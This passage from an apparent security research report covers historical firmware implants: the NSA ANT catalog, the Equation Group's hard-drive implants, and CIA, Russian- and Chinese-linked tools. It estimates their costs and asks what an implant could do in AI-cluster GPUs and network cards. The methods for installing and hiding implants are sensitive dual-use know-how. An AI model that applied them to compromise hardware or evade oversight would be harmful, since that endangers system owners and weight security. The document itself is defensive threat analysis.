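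The COTTONMOUTH-I plug contained a TRINITY and a HOWLERMONKEY, which together cost about $7,000, a third of the plug's price. Hardware also took time to make. HOWLERMONKEY took three months to deliver, while DEITYBOUNCE and IRONCHEF were available immediately.

SOMBERKNAVE, a software implant that gave isolated Windows XP computers a hidden wireless connection, does not fit this reading because it cost $50,000. The price may have included support or a share of the development cost, but the catalog page does not explain it.

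The $0 prices leave out most of what an operation needed. IRONCHEF and GINSU were both listed at $0, but neither price included the hardware the product required. IRONCHEF needed a hardware implant in the server, and GINSU, which restored deleted spying software, needed a circuit board that someone had to plug into the target's computer. One price in the catalog does include some labor. GODSURGE, an implant for Dell PowerEdge servers that used a small device attached to the motherboard, cost $500 with installation, compared with $0 for DEITYBOUNCE, which targeted the same family of servers. Even the $500 would not have covered the effort of getting hold of the server.

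The price also excludes engineering. Engineers had to work out how each product's firmware started, write code that fitted into it, test the result on every supported version and update it when the manufacturer released a new one. The agency had to pay for this work whether it infected one machine or a thousand, and hardware implants added a further cost for each machine. The next section estimates the cost of the engineering.

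That difference made firmware implants attractive for wide use in principle, but the Equation Group apparently used its firmware module on very few computers. The $0 price shows that the implants were cheap to copy, but it doesn't show that the agency used them freely.

### Remote installation

The pages for DEITYBOUNCE, SWAP and IRATEMONK list two ways to install the implants, "remote access or interdiction". To install one remotely, operators ran a program on the target machine that rewrote the firmware, so they had to control the machine first. The JETPLOW page explicitly limits remote installation to firewalls that already had BANANAGLEE on them.

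For HEADWATER, operators sent the implant to the router over the internet, installed it with an upgrade command and waited for a reboot. The catalog page does not explain how they gained the access needed to issue that command. They could have stolen an administrator's password or exploited a flaw in the router's software, but either would have been a separate break-in before the installation described on the page.

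*Der Spiegel*'s *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) describes how TAO made such break-ins. The unit had once relied on emails with links to infected websites, which worked less than 1 percent of the time, according to an internal presentation. TAO then developed a set of tools called QUANTUM. When a target's traffic passed a cable or router that the NSA was monitoring, the system tried to answer the target's request for a web page before the real website could. If it answered first, the browser loaded a page from an NSA server, which attacked known weaknesses in that browser. According to the presentation, some QUANTUM missions had success rates as high as 80 percent.

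The magazine also reported that, according to a US budget plan, the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers worldwide by the end of 2013. The NSA installed by far the largest share of these implants over the internet. The figure covers implants of every kind and doesn't show how many were in firmware. It does suggest that TAO could have installed firmware implants on far more machines than it had reason to.

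### Interdiction

In an interdiction, the agency intercepts goods on their way to a customer, tampers with them and sends them on. *Der Spiegel* reported that TAO could divert a target's new computer to secret workshops called "load stations", where agents carefully opened the package and installed software or hardware implants. After delivery, operators could carry out the remaining steps remotely.

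IRONCHEF and GINSU both depended on hardware inside the computer, so someone had to open the case. The NSA could install DEITYBOUNCE either by hacking the server or through physical access. According to the catalog, a "non-technical operator" could install it with a USB stick during an interdiction.

The experts had built their knowledge of the firmware into the tool, so the person handling the server needed only to know how to use the stick, and more people could do the job. TAO also worked with the CIA and FBI, which had informants in places that its own hackers could not easily reach. Only six BIOS versions were supported, so the planners still needed to know quite precisely which server was in the box, or bring a tool that could check. The page mentions the USB stick only in connection with interdiction, so it is not evidence that untrained people carried one into a working data center.

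An internal NSA document called these interceptions some of TAO's "most productive operations", according to *Der Spiegel*, but the magazine did not identify any specific shipment. The best-known case became public in 2014, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* reproduced an NSA newsletter article from June 2010, with photographs of staff opening a Cisco box and working on its contents. The article describes an intercepted device that contacted the NSA's servers several months after delivery and gave the agency access to the customer's network. A fuller version released later identifies the customer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which used the equipment in Syria's internet backbone.

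The newsletter is good evidence that the NSA intercepted network equipment and that at least one operation succeeded. It is probably the document *Der Spiegel* quoted, since both use the same phrase about productive operations, so it does not independently confirm the magazine's account. It also does not specify whether the implant was in the device's firmware or in added hardware.

Kaspersky's report on the Equation Group provides a different kind of evidence, hostile code that the company recovered. After a scientific conference in Houston in 2009, some participants received a CD of conference material in the mail. The disc also contained an installer for DoubleFantasy, a small program the group used to check whether it had the right target. Kaspersky did not believe the organizers were responsible, and it could not establish how or where the attackers had tampered with the discs. It also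 found an Oracle database installation disc with an installer for EquationLaser, one of the group's early spying programs.

The CDs show that the group could use a delivery its target was expecting, but the discs carried ordinary spying software. Replacing a disc is also much easier than opening and resealing a server. Together, the cases show that the NSA intercepted hardware and that the Equation Group infected goods in the mail, but no one has published firmware from an intercepted device and shown that it contained one of the catalog's implants.

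### What the manufacturers said

Several manufacturers told *Der Spiegel* that they had not helped the NSA or did not know of the implants. Cisco said that it "does not work with any government to modify our equipment" and does not build in back doors. Appelbaum and colleagues reported that Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they had no knowledge of such modifications. Hewlett-Packard said it did "not believe any of it to be true", according to *Der Spiegel*. Dell told the magazine only that it "respects and complies with the laws of all countries in which it operates", though it denied elsewhere that it worked with any government to compromise its products.

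These statements differ slightly in what they cover. A company may not know about an implant that exploits its product, or a few employees may know about it when the spokesperson does not. Dell's reply to the magazine does not rule out cooperation under a legal order.

But the catalog gives no sign that the companies helped or knew, and an attacker who could use a device's upgrade function or open its box in transit could install an implant without their help or knowledge. Schneier wrote in a comment under Schneier on Security's *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* that the companies seemed clearly not to be collaborators in this program.

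The strongest reason to believe the NSA could manage without manufacturers' help is that the catalog offers implants for Huawei's firewalls and routers. Huawei, a Chinese company, had no plausible motive to help the NSA and CIA break into its equipment. An American manufacturer could still have helped with some other product, but the Huawei implants mean that a firmware implant alone is no evidence of the manufacturer's involvement.

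## What the implants cost to build and maintain

The $0 prices in the ANT catalog exclude the cost of engineers' labor, and no public document gives a separate figure for their firmware work. The closest figures are for GENIE, the program that paid for TAO's hacking as a whole. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) draws on a classified budget that Snowden leaked and describes GENIE as a $652 million project with 1,870 staff. In 2011, GENIE had active implants on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448 of them, about one in eight.

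Those numbers mix two years. The budget exhibit, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*, gives $652 million and 1,870 positions as the request for fiscal year 2013. In 2011 the program spent $615 million and had 1,566 positions. The 2011 spending works out to about $8,900 for each machine with an active implant, or $73,000 for each one in full use. These are crude averages, because some of the implants probably dated from earlier years and the money also paid for operators and listening posts. They are still a better guide than the catalog to what the NSA spent to run an implant, as opposed to copying one.

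The NSA was limited more by staff than by the supply of implants. According to Gellman and Nakashima, the need for human operators had kept the number of implants down until the agency introduced TURBINE, an automated system that could manage "potentially millions of implants". The exhibit's targets for 2013 also suggest a shortage of staff. The NSA wanted a presence on 85,000 to 96,000 machines, but expected to cite only 750 to 800 sources of access in its intelligence reports.

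Firmware's share of the money is unknown because the exhibit doesn't list it separately from other tools. About half of the 2013 request, $329 million, was for a sub-project called Deployable Tools, which had 587 of the positions. A $25.1 million increase was meant partly to help tools persist on their targets, but it also covered secret purchases of software flaws, and a tool can persist without being in firmware.

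The exhibit does give a cost for one operation that resembles interdiction. The budget fell by $3.4 million because a one-year "supply chain effort" to deliver implanted equipment to al-Qaeda was ending. The exhibit doesn't identify the equipment or specify whether the implants were in its firmware. But the sum is more than twice the catalog price of 50 of the most expensive USB implants, so reaching a difficult target could cost far more than the device.

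### A list of unfinished work

The best evidence about the engineering is an internal NSA wiki page, *S3285/InternProjects*, on which TAO's Persistence Division listed possible projects for interns. *Der Spiegel* published it in January 2015. Statewatch's *USA-NSA* includes an extract from the magazine's article that attributes the documents to Snowden. Since the ANT catalog probably came from someone else, the wiki page is separate confirmation that IRATEMONK existed.

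Archives give different dates for the page. The commenter who quoted it under Kaspersky's announcement called it a 2006 list, but 2006 is the date of a classification guide cited in the footer. One entry suggests starting work right away on a new file system that Fedora, a version of Linux, was expected to adopt in release 17 or 18. Fedora 17 came out in May 2012, so the entry is older than that, probably from 2011 or early 2012. Other entries may be older still, because people edit wiki pages a piece at a time.

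Eight of the projects would have extended IRATEMONK or the same technique to more drives.

| Target | Work proposed |
|---|---|
| New Seagate drives, including hybrids | Reverse engineering, then updates to the supporting programs |
| Hitachi drives | A new firmware implant and support for it in the other programs |
| Fujitsu drives | The same |
| Samsung drives | Support for more models |
| Solid-state drives | A new firmware implant and support for it in the other programs |
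| USB drives | An implant that can edit files from inside the drive, since computers rarely start from a USB drive |
| Servers with RAID | A study of whether an implant is feasible |
| Self-encrypting drives | A way past their protections |

The entry for solid-state drives shows what a port involved. An engineer first had to work out how the drive's firmware operated and write an implant to fit inside it. The engineer then had to update the host's start-up code to communicate with the new implant, and add support for the new drive type to WICKEDVICAR, a program that surveyed and infected drives remotely. WICKEDVICAR's name and function suggest that it succeeded the catalog's SLICKERVICAR. Finally, the engineer had to add the drive to a database tool for firmware and implants. The Hitachi and Fujitsu entries list equivalent parts.

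The page calls its contents "ideas about possible future projects", so it doesn't prove that anyone carried out the projects. The samples Kaspersky recovered suggest that the NSA completed some of them, because the later installer added support for solid-state drives and for drives from Hitachi and Toshiba, which had taken over Fujitsu's drive business in 2009. If the installer belonged to IRATEMONK, as it probably did, the NSA completed at least the Hitachi and solid-state ports within three years of the earlier version.

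None of the IRATEMONK entries includes a time estimate. The page's estimate of four to six months applies only to POLITERAIN, a team whose job was to damage or destroy computers remotely. One of the team's projects would have used a drive's own erase feature to destroy data. Another would have wiped the BIOS of a brand of server used by many rival governments, and the team would not give that project to first-time interns. Destroying a device is generally easier than hiding in it, because the attacker doesn't need the device to keep working.

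Still, the division thought an intern with expert colleagues could do useful work on a port, which would have been unrealistic if every new drive had meant starting from scratch. The recovered installer is also consistent with reusing code between drives, because it combines code specific to each drive type with general functions that work on all of them.

### Keeping old implants working

Several entries concern products that had stopped working on some targets or never worked on them. SWAP, which the 2008 catalog described as deployed, depended on a tool that created a hidden area on the disk. The tool supported only drives with the older IDE connection, so SWAP could not be used on newer machines until someone updated the tool. In the catalog, IRATEMONK did not support systems with RAID hardware, and about three years later the division was still asking whether an implant for them was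 possible. An intern would have had to find out which commands RAID controllers pass on to the drives and where each arrangement of disks keeps the boot record.

Changes to the host's software could also disable a firmware implant. IRATEMONK and the division's similar products relied on one program, CASTLECRASHER, to run their spying software inside Windows. CASTLECRASHER failed on computers with 360 Safe, a security product that Antiy Labs associated mainly with Chinese customers. So an ordinary antivirus program could block the payload of several implants without examining any firmware. The division wanted an alternative to CASTLECRASHER for Windows, had no equivalent for Apple computers, and needed to support several more file systems.

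Testing was also slow. The division ran some IRATEMONK tests on real drives, and these took "many hours/days to complete". Every new drive model or firmware version added to the backlog.

Manufacturers' security features were a more serious obstacle. Self-encrypting drives had protections that "often thwart" the developers' attempts to modify firmware, and the page lists this among the division's harder problems. "Often" implies that the developers sometimes succeeded. But by about 2012 the agency had encountered commercial drives that it could not reliably infect, and firmware signing has since made infection harder still.

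### Network cards on the intern page

Two entries deal with network cards, which matter more than drives for an AI cluster. BERSERKR was a back door in a computer's BIOS that ran in System Management Mode, hidden from the operating system. It could communicate through the network card independently of the operating system, but it needed its own driver for each type of card. Adding drivers was a major way of extending it to new targets, and at the time it supported no wireless cards.

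The other entry described a sabotage project. POLITERAIN had found a method that "may be able to remotely brick network cards" (permanently disable them) and wanted an intern to turn it into a usable tool.

BERSERKR used the network card from outside, and the sabotage tool would have broken the card. The page proposes no spying implant in the card's own firmware, but it is only a list of work for interns, and the NSA could have kept a more advanced project off it. The BERSERKR entry does show that each type of network card needed separate work, which added to the cost as it did for drives.

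### Did the developers have the manufacturers' documents?

How much work a port takes depends heavily on what the developers know at the start. Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's lead researcher on the case, told Reuters that the developers must have had the drives' source code, the human-readable version of the firmware. He saw "zero chance" of anyone rewriting a drive's firmware from public information, according to the Reuters report as carried by The Moscow Times (2015). Threatpost reported a weaker claim from his colleague Vitaly Kamluk, who thought the attackers had probably obtained each manufacturer's internal manuals, perhaps from an insider or by hacking.

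*Drive Firmware Security* is closer to Kamluk's view. It concludes that the installer used so many obscure functions, specific to each type of drive, that its developers probably had some internal documents. Many of the Western Digital commands appear in a 2006 manual for one of the company's own tools, a copy of which is now online. But the command the module used to look for an existing implant was not in that manual or anywhere else on the internet.

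That missing command suggests that the developers had inside help, but doesn't prove it. A drive's firmware has to contain the code for every command it accepts, so someone who can read the firmware can find commands that no manual lists. Ryan Miceli did this on a different Western Digital drive and found a table with 67 entries for the company's private commands (*HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1*, 2026).

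The intern page is the strongest evidence against Raiu's position. According to the page, support for the newest Seagate drives would "primarily be a reverse engineering effort", with further work to follow "if successful". The NSA would have had little reason to plan the work this way if it had the source code for those drives. It could still have had the code for other manufacturers' drives or for older models, and Seagate manuals that made the reverse engineering easier.

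Western Digital told Reuters that it "has not provided its source code to government agencies". This doesn't rule out that the company provided manuals, or that someone stole the code or passed it on without the company's knowledge. Former intelligence operatives told Reuters that the NSA could also obtain source code by posing as a software developer, or through the security reviews that the government requires before buying some products. None of them said that the NSA had obtained hard-drive code in either way.

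The developers probably had some internal manuals but did not need source code for every drive. The independent projects described below show that a small team can alter a drive's firmware without source code. It is harder to explain how the developers covered so many manufacturers without any documents, although a large, experienced team might have managed it.

### What small teams achieved

Outsiders had built working drive backdoors before Kaspersky announced its discovery. Vice's *The NSA's Undetectable Hard Drive Hack Was First Demonstrated a Year Ago* described the paper by Zaddach and colleagues as reading almost exactly like Kaspersky's findings. The comparison is fair for the basic idea, but the outsiders' projects were much narrower than the Equation Group's tool.

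| Project | People and time | Drives modified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaddach and colleagues, 2013 | A team, about ten person-months | One model | Lasting backdoor that altered data on its way to the disk |
| Domburg, 2013 | One person, longer than expected | One model | Backdoor that changed a web server's password file |
| MalwareTech, 2015 | One person | One model | Drive that loaded hostile start-up code into Windows XP |
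| Miceli, about 2025 | One person, about a week of 20-hour days | One of four attempted | Temporary change that delayed the drive's replies |

Zaddach and colleagues worked only from public information and reverse engineering, and much of their effort went into building tools. They built a rig to cut the drive's power and restart it automatically. Because the drive's processor had no built-in support for debugging, they also wrote a small debugger and inserted it into the drive's memory. They were lucky that the drive they chose had a diagnostic menu that could print parts of the running firmware.

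The backdoor slowed writing from 37.91 to 37.57 megabytes per second, a difference that showed up only when the host's file cache was off. With the cache on, as in normal use, the backdoored drive's speed was indistinguishable from the unmodified drive's.

After ten person-months of work, the backdoor was still unstable, and the researchers saw little reason to fix the instability because they had already shown that the attack was feasible. They expected that porting the backdoor to another model from the same manufacturer would take only limited work. Two drives from one product family were almost identical inside, which supports this, but the researchers did not report completing a port.

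Jeroen Domburg, a software developer also known as Sprite_TM, did similar work independently on another manufacturer's drive. The drive's controller chip had no technical documents, and he got in through a debugging connection described on a web forum, according to Hackaday's *Sprite_TM OHM2013 Talk Hacking Hard Drive Controller Chips* (2013). The chip had three processor cores with different functions.

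A particular piece of text triggered Domburg's backdoor. As iTnews' *Hardware hack grants remote persistent password bypassing* explains, an attacker could put the text in a request to a web server, which would log it to the disk. From then on, the drive replaced the server's stored passwords with one the attacker chose, even after the owner reinstalled the operating system. In Hackaday's *Judge Spotlight* (2014), Domburg said that reading the drive's firmware had taken far longer than expected. Drives run large, dense programs and have no user interface to provide clues.

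The 2015 project by a researcher writing as MalwareTech came closest to IRATEMONK's main function. According to Hackaday's *Hard Drive Rootkit Is Frighteningly Persistent* (2015), the modified firmware changed data in the drive's cache before the host received it, which let it load hostile start-up code. The code was small enough to fit in the firmware and would survive reformatting. It targeted Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting the year before. *Hard Disk Firmware Hacking Part 5* (MalwareTech, 2015) estimates that someone holding the drive could infect it in about five seconds with a purpose-built device. The preparation took much longer, and MalwareTech complained that most of the earlier research was either wrong or did not apply to the drive.

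Miceli quoted that complaint because the same thing had happened a decade later. Miceli was trying to break into an Xbox 360 games console and wanted a drive that answered certain requests a few hundred milliseconds late. Miceli tried four drives and got as far as modifying the code on only one, a Western Digital model. Miceli could not find the firmware for a Hitachi drive or identify the type of processor that a Samsung drive's code was written for. For the fourth drive, a Samsung solid-state model, Miceli got the firmware from Lenovo's website, inside an update program that also covered more than two dozen other models. Miceli prepared it for analysis and then set it aside.

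On the Western Digital drive, the patch delayed replies by about 450 milliseconds instead of the planned 200. It was stored only in the drive's working memory, so cutting the power would have erased it. The console attack then started working without the patch, and Miceli stopped.

A week is therefore too low an estimate for a persistent implant. Miceli also had a head start because data-recovery specialists had already copied some of the firmware with a professional repair tool and posted it online. Miceli did this part of the project without AI.

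### Fixed cost, cost per device family and upkeep

The public evidence supports only rough estimates. Civilians in GENIE's tools sub-project averaged about $140,000 a year in pay and benefits. At that rate, the ten person-months that Zaddach and colleagues spent on their prototype would have cost the NSA about $117,000. The later version of the Equation Group's installer covered 12 categories of drive. If each took ten person-months, all 12 would have taken ten person-years and cost $1.4 million. A reliable implant takes more work than a prototype, but even at five times the cost, the whole set would have come to about $7 million over several years. GENIE's budget for a single year was more than 90 times as large.

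This calculation leaves out the fixed cost of the expertise and the shared programs for installing implants, running payloads and testing. No source gives a figure for it. *Drive Firmware Security* estimates that the installer alone had been in development for at least several years, and Kamluk said it takes years to master writing drive firmware. Few people had the necessary skills. Kaspersky's researchers needed months just to understand how the module communicated with different drives, and Antiy Labs said its analysis was going very slowly because its team lacked knowledge of drive firmware. For a state, finding and keeping such specialists was probably harder than paying them.

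Once that foundation was in place, the cost depended on how many device families the agency wanted to cover, and hardly at all on how many machines it infected. An agency that spies on many kinds of people needs implants for many kinds of drive, but an AI cluster is more uniform. The 9,216 GPUs in NVIDIA's reference design could all be the same model, and one implant would then cover them all if it supported their firmware version. That implant could cost much more than one for a drive, since these figures come from drives that mostly did not check signatures.

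Upkeep is the cost that the catalog's one-time prices reflect least. The NSA had to keep up with new drives, connections, file systems and security products, and in about 2012 it had unfinished work on all of them. If it had stopped this work, it could have kept many of the machines it had already infected for as long as their owners didn't change the hardware or operating system. But within a few years it would have had little it could install on new machines.

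## Firmware implants attributed to other agencies and states

Besides the NSA's firmware implants, researchers and governments have attributed others to groups linked to Russia and China, and leaked documents describe several at the CIA. Nearly all of these other implants are in motherboard firmware or network equipment. The documented cases in peripherals are the Equation Group's hard drive implants and a CIA implant in a network adapter, so the precedent for peripherals comes from US agencies.

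| Case | Device | Evidence | Attributed to | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic Screwdriver, leaked 2017 | Apple network adapter | Leaked manual | CIA | Very firmly |
| LoJax, 2018 | PC motherboard | Recovered sample | APT28, linked to Russia | Fairly firmly, from shared internet domains |
| iLOBleed, 2021 | BMC in HP servers | Recovered sample | Nobody | Author unknown |
| MoonBounce, 2022 | PC motherboard | Recovered sample | APT41, linked to China | "Considerable confidence" |
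| BlackTech, 2023 | Routers, including Cisco's | Government advisory | BlackTech, linked to China | Stated without reservation by five agencies |
| RayInitiator, 2025 | Cisco firewalls | Recovered sample | The group behind an earlier campaign, ArcaneDoor | High confidence in the group, but Cisco named no state |

In most of these attributions, analysts first tie the code to a hacking group, and then someone ties the group to a state. The samples mostly help with the first step.

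### The CIA's network adapter

On 23 March 2017 WikiLeaks published documents about CIA tools for Apple computers in its Vault 7 series. One tool, Sonic Screwdriver, came from the agency's Embedded Development Branch, according to MacRumors' *WikiLeaks Continues 'Vault 7' With New Documents Detailing Mac-Related CIA Exploits* (2017). Its manual, dated 29 November 2012, covers an Apple adapter that connects a Mac's Thunderbolt port to a wired network. CIO's *Wikileaks documents show CIA's Mac and iPhone compromises* explains that the adapter's modified firmware forces a MacBook to start from a USB stick or DVD, even if the owner has set a password to prevent this. The operator can then read the Mac's disk from another operating system.

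An adapter of this kind is a simple network card, so the CIA had evidently learned to alter a network device's firmware by 2012. But the agency altered its own adapter, not the target's, and someone had to plug it in. Sonic Screwdriver provided initial access to a Mac rather than persistence on it.

The CIA's tool may not have taken much original research either. *Sonic Screwdriver*, a hardware researcher's notes on the leak, puts the tool at about the level of a public talk at the 2012 Black Hat security conference and assumes the CIA built on that talk. The notes also caution that the leaked documents were old and almost certainly did not reflect the state of the art.

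WikiLeaks' release text, which Transcend reposted, describes DarkSeaSkies, a CIA implant that persists in the boot firmware of a MacBook Air, and a similar tool called DerStarke. According to the text, the CIA was still relying on such tools and updating them in 2016.

CIO called the documents "purported" CIA material at the time. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, of leaking the Vault 7 files, which leaves little doubt that they were genuine. But like the ANT catalog, they don't show how often anyone used the tools.

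### Motherboard firmware

UEFI, the modern replacement for the BIOS, is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, so an implant there can survive the hard drive being wiped or replaced. In September 2018 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding a malicious module in a victim's UEFI firmware. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) called it the first UEFI rootkit (malware that hides deep in a system) detected in the wild. McAfee had already found a UEFI rootkit in 2015, according to Bisson (2018), but it was among files stolen from the Italian commercial spyware vendor Hacking Team, not on a victim's computer.

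The developers of LoJax borrowed their method from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program that uses a module in the motherboard's firmware to restore itself after a thief reinstalls the operating system or replaces the drive. According to Bisson, LoJax does the same but contacts the attackers' server instead. ESET recognized some of the server domains because the group it calls Sednit, also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear, had used them with an earlier backdoor. The targets were in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Trend Micro's *LoJax UEFI Rootkit Used in Cyberespionage*.

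Shared domains are good evidence of a common operator, since whoever controls the domain receives the stolen data. The link to Russia depends on what else investigators know about the group, which Paganini (2018) describes as "Russia-linked" in *Russian Sednit APT used the first UEFI rootkit of ever in attacks*.

Kaspersky disclosed MoonBounce in January 2022. It was the third publicly known implant in a motherboard's flash chip, after LoJax and MosaicRegressor, according to Duo's *MoonBounce UEFI malware uncovered in targeted attack*. The attackers changed a single component of the firmware to take over the start-up sequence. SecurityWeek reported that nobody knew how they got the change into the firmware.

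Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent* (2022) attributed the attack "with considerable confidence" to APT41, a group that Security Affairs describes as China-linked. Kaspersky dated the implant's first appearance to spring 2021 and discovered it at the end of that year, so it probably went unnoticed for more than six months.

Some malware with "UEFI" in its name is stored in a disk partition that UEFI reads at start-up, not in firmware, and formatting the disk usually removes it. In October 2026 Kaspersky reported new boot-level malware called BlackX. Attackers used it on Central Asian diplomatic networks after gaining administrator access, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). It exploits old start-up programs that the computers still trusted. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting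 Baton Drop* (2026) compares it to BlackLotus, earlier malware that kept its files on the disk. BlackX therefore shows that attackers are still interested in the start-up process, but it isn't good evidence of another firmware implant.

### A server's management controller

On 28 December 2021 the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, the implant found in hardware closest to that of an AI server. It infects iLO, the BMC that HP builds into its servers. Attackers had used it to wipe servers at Iranian organizations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Code in the iLO has more control over the server than the operating system does, and Security Affairs reported that security software cannot detect it without inspecting the iLO itself. Amnpardaz said the implant survived firmware upgrades.

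iLOBleed is unusual among these cases because the attackers used it for sabotage. Wiping a server gives its owner a reason to investigate, so at some point the attackers must have valued the damage more than staying hidden.

Amnpardaz and the server maker HPE disagreed about which servers were at risk. HPE (2022) traced the problem to a flaw in iLO 4 that it had patched in 2017, and said the newer iLO 5 was not affected. Someone from Amnpardaz replied in an HPE Community forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), that the attacks had also reached the firmware of fully patched servers, including the newer G10 generation, though Amnpardaz had found the persistent malware itself only on iLO 4. Both accounts could be true if the attackers had a second way in, such as a stolen administrator password.

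Nobody has established who made iLOBleed. SecurityWeek wrote that its sophistication suggested an advanced group and mentioned that people suspect the United States and Israel of other cyberattacks on Iran. This suggests a plausible motive for both countries, but it is not evidence that either made iLOBleed. The ANT catalog's IRONCHEF also targeted an HP server, but it relied on hardware added to the machine, so the two implants are only slightly similar.

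Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) remain an attractive target. In August 2026 the company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. An attacker could exploit these flaws, but they are not evidence that anyone has installed an implant.

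### Routers and firewalls

In September 2023 the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Japan's police and cybersecurity center warned that a group called BlackTech was modifying router firmware without detection. NSA's *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware* (2023) links the group to China in its title. The NSA has an interest in publicizing a rival's operations, but the other four agencies signed the same warning.

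iTnews' *CISA warns China's BlackTech had control of routers* reported that BlackTech got into the routers through weak administrator passwords, and that Cisco saw no evidence the group had used a vulnerability. As with the Equation Group's hard-drive implants, control of the machine was enough to install new firmware.

In the best-documented case, several governments asked Cisco in May 2025 to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco gave affected customers software for detecting the attack and examined firmware extracted from infected devices. In some cases, the attackers had modified the firewall's start-up firmware so that their access survived reboots and software upgrades (Cisco, 2025). Cisco saw this only on models designed before it introduced Secure Boot, which checks the signature on start-up code.

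*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), an analysis by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a two-part firewall implant. RayInitiator, the persistent part, changes the start-up code and waits for a request containing values unique to that victim. The operators use this request to load LINE VIPER, the spying program, into memory. LINE VIPER can capture network traffic, record administrators' commands, suppress log messages and let the attackers' devices skip the login checks. Some of the infected firewalls were running fully patched software at the time of the investigation.

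The NSA had offered a similar implant, JETPLOW, in its ANT catalog 17 years earlier. It also used firmware to keep a separate spying program on Cisco ASA firewalls. Any attacker who wants to stay on a firewall has good reason to keep the persistent part small and load the rest later, so the similarity does not point to a common author.

Cisco linked the attacks "with high confidence" to the group behind ArcaneDoor, a campaign it had reported in 2024, but did not say which country the group worked for. The Stack's *Firestarter backdoor used for persistence on Cisco boxes in widespread campaign* cites China-linked groups' record of attacking network devices. One such group hacked more than 20,000 Fortinet devices in 2022 and 2023, using malware that survived reboots and firmware upgrades. That record makes China a reasonable suspect for the Cisco attacks, but the evidence is circumstantial.

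The same group reappeared in 2026. On 23 April, CISA (2026) and the NCSC published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, a backdoor on newer Cisco firewalls. According to CyberScoop, CISA had found it on a device at a US federal agency after noticing suspicious connections. This time the attackers hid in the firewall's operating system. The backdoor survived an upgrade to the September 2025 fixes. Cisco advised that unplugging the power cord would remove it but an ordinary reboot would not. The attackers may have switched to the operating system because the newer models check their start-up code, or because a backdoor there was good enough.

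### The search for accelerator implants

Two news searches run on 6 December 2026, one for GPUs and one for network cards and data processing units, found no report of a firmware implant in any of these devices outside a laboratory. The searches did not cover the research literature or the wider web, so a more obscure report may exist.

The nearest match was malware that conceals its use of GPUs. Attackers got into Linux machines through an exposed component of Ray, a system for spreading AI work across many computers, and used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. They hid this with a modified copy of the NVIDIA library that monitoring programs use to measure GPU activity, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026). The library runs on the host, so the attackers could deceive the owner without changing the GPU's firmware,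 which would have taken more effort.

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium of how an attacker who had compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Still, NVIDIA's participation suggests that the manufacturer takes attacks below the operating system seriously.

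In December 2026, Google and Anthropic reported that their AI models had independently found an 18-year-old flaw in UEFI firmware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes it as a critical flaw that can be used to bypass Secure Boot. Nobody found an implant, but attackers could use similar models to look for weaknesses in other firmware, including accelerator firmware.

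### Rarely attacked or rarely inspected?

*Drive Firmware Security* lists only three kinds of component in which real-world firmware attacks have been found: drives, motherboard firmware and BMCs. It adds that drives have received much less public research than the other two. Drives are the only peripheral on the list, even with routers and firewalls included. This may be because attackers seldom target peripherals or because investigators seldom check them.

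The way these discoveries came about favors the second explanation. Kaspersky found MoonBounce in the logs of a scanner it had built to check motherboard firmware. ESET said when it announced LoJax that it was the only major security vendor with a dedicated layer of UEFI protection. Cisco, which makes the affected firewalls, could extract and study their firmware with the help of several governments. Researchers have recovered evidence of the hard-drive implant only because its installer was still on victims' computers.

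However, the ANT catalog supports the first explanation. It shows what an agency had built, so its contents don't depend on where investigators looked. Of the thirteen firmware implants on its published pages, only IRATEMONK is for a peripheral. The CIA's leaked Apple tools are similar. They use boot firmware implants for persistence and a modified adapter only for initial access.

Attackers had good reasons to prefer motherboard firmware, routers and firewalls to most peripherals, which offer less access. Motherboard firmware can control everything that runs after it, and routers and firewalls are often reachable from the internet.

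Both explanations are probably partly right. The catalog suggests a real preference for motherboards and network equipment, but it covers only part of one agency's tools from 2008 and 2009. The NSA later planned to extend its hard-drive implant, which suggests it thought peripherals were worth the effort when they provided something it wanted.

The preference may not carry over to AI clusters. A GPU that holds a model's weights is a much more valuable target than an ordinary peripheral was in 2008, and a cluster's network cards carry valuable data, as routers do. The absence of known accelerator implants is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has built one.

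## What an implant in a GPU or network card could do

Nobody has published a firmware implant from a real accelerator, so any account of what one could probably do has to rely on the hardware's design and on laboratory attacks. For GPUs, that account starts with the small processors that manage the chip.

### The controllers inside an NVIDIA GPU

These processors, or controllers, start the GPU, allocate its memory and handle its encryption keys, and each runs its own firmware. NVIDIA has published little about them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of what the controllers do by observing how NVIDIA's driver communicates with an H100 and comparing the results with the company's patents. The H100 is a data-center GPU from Hopper, the generation before the B300's Blackwell.

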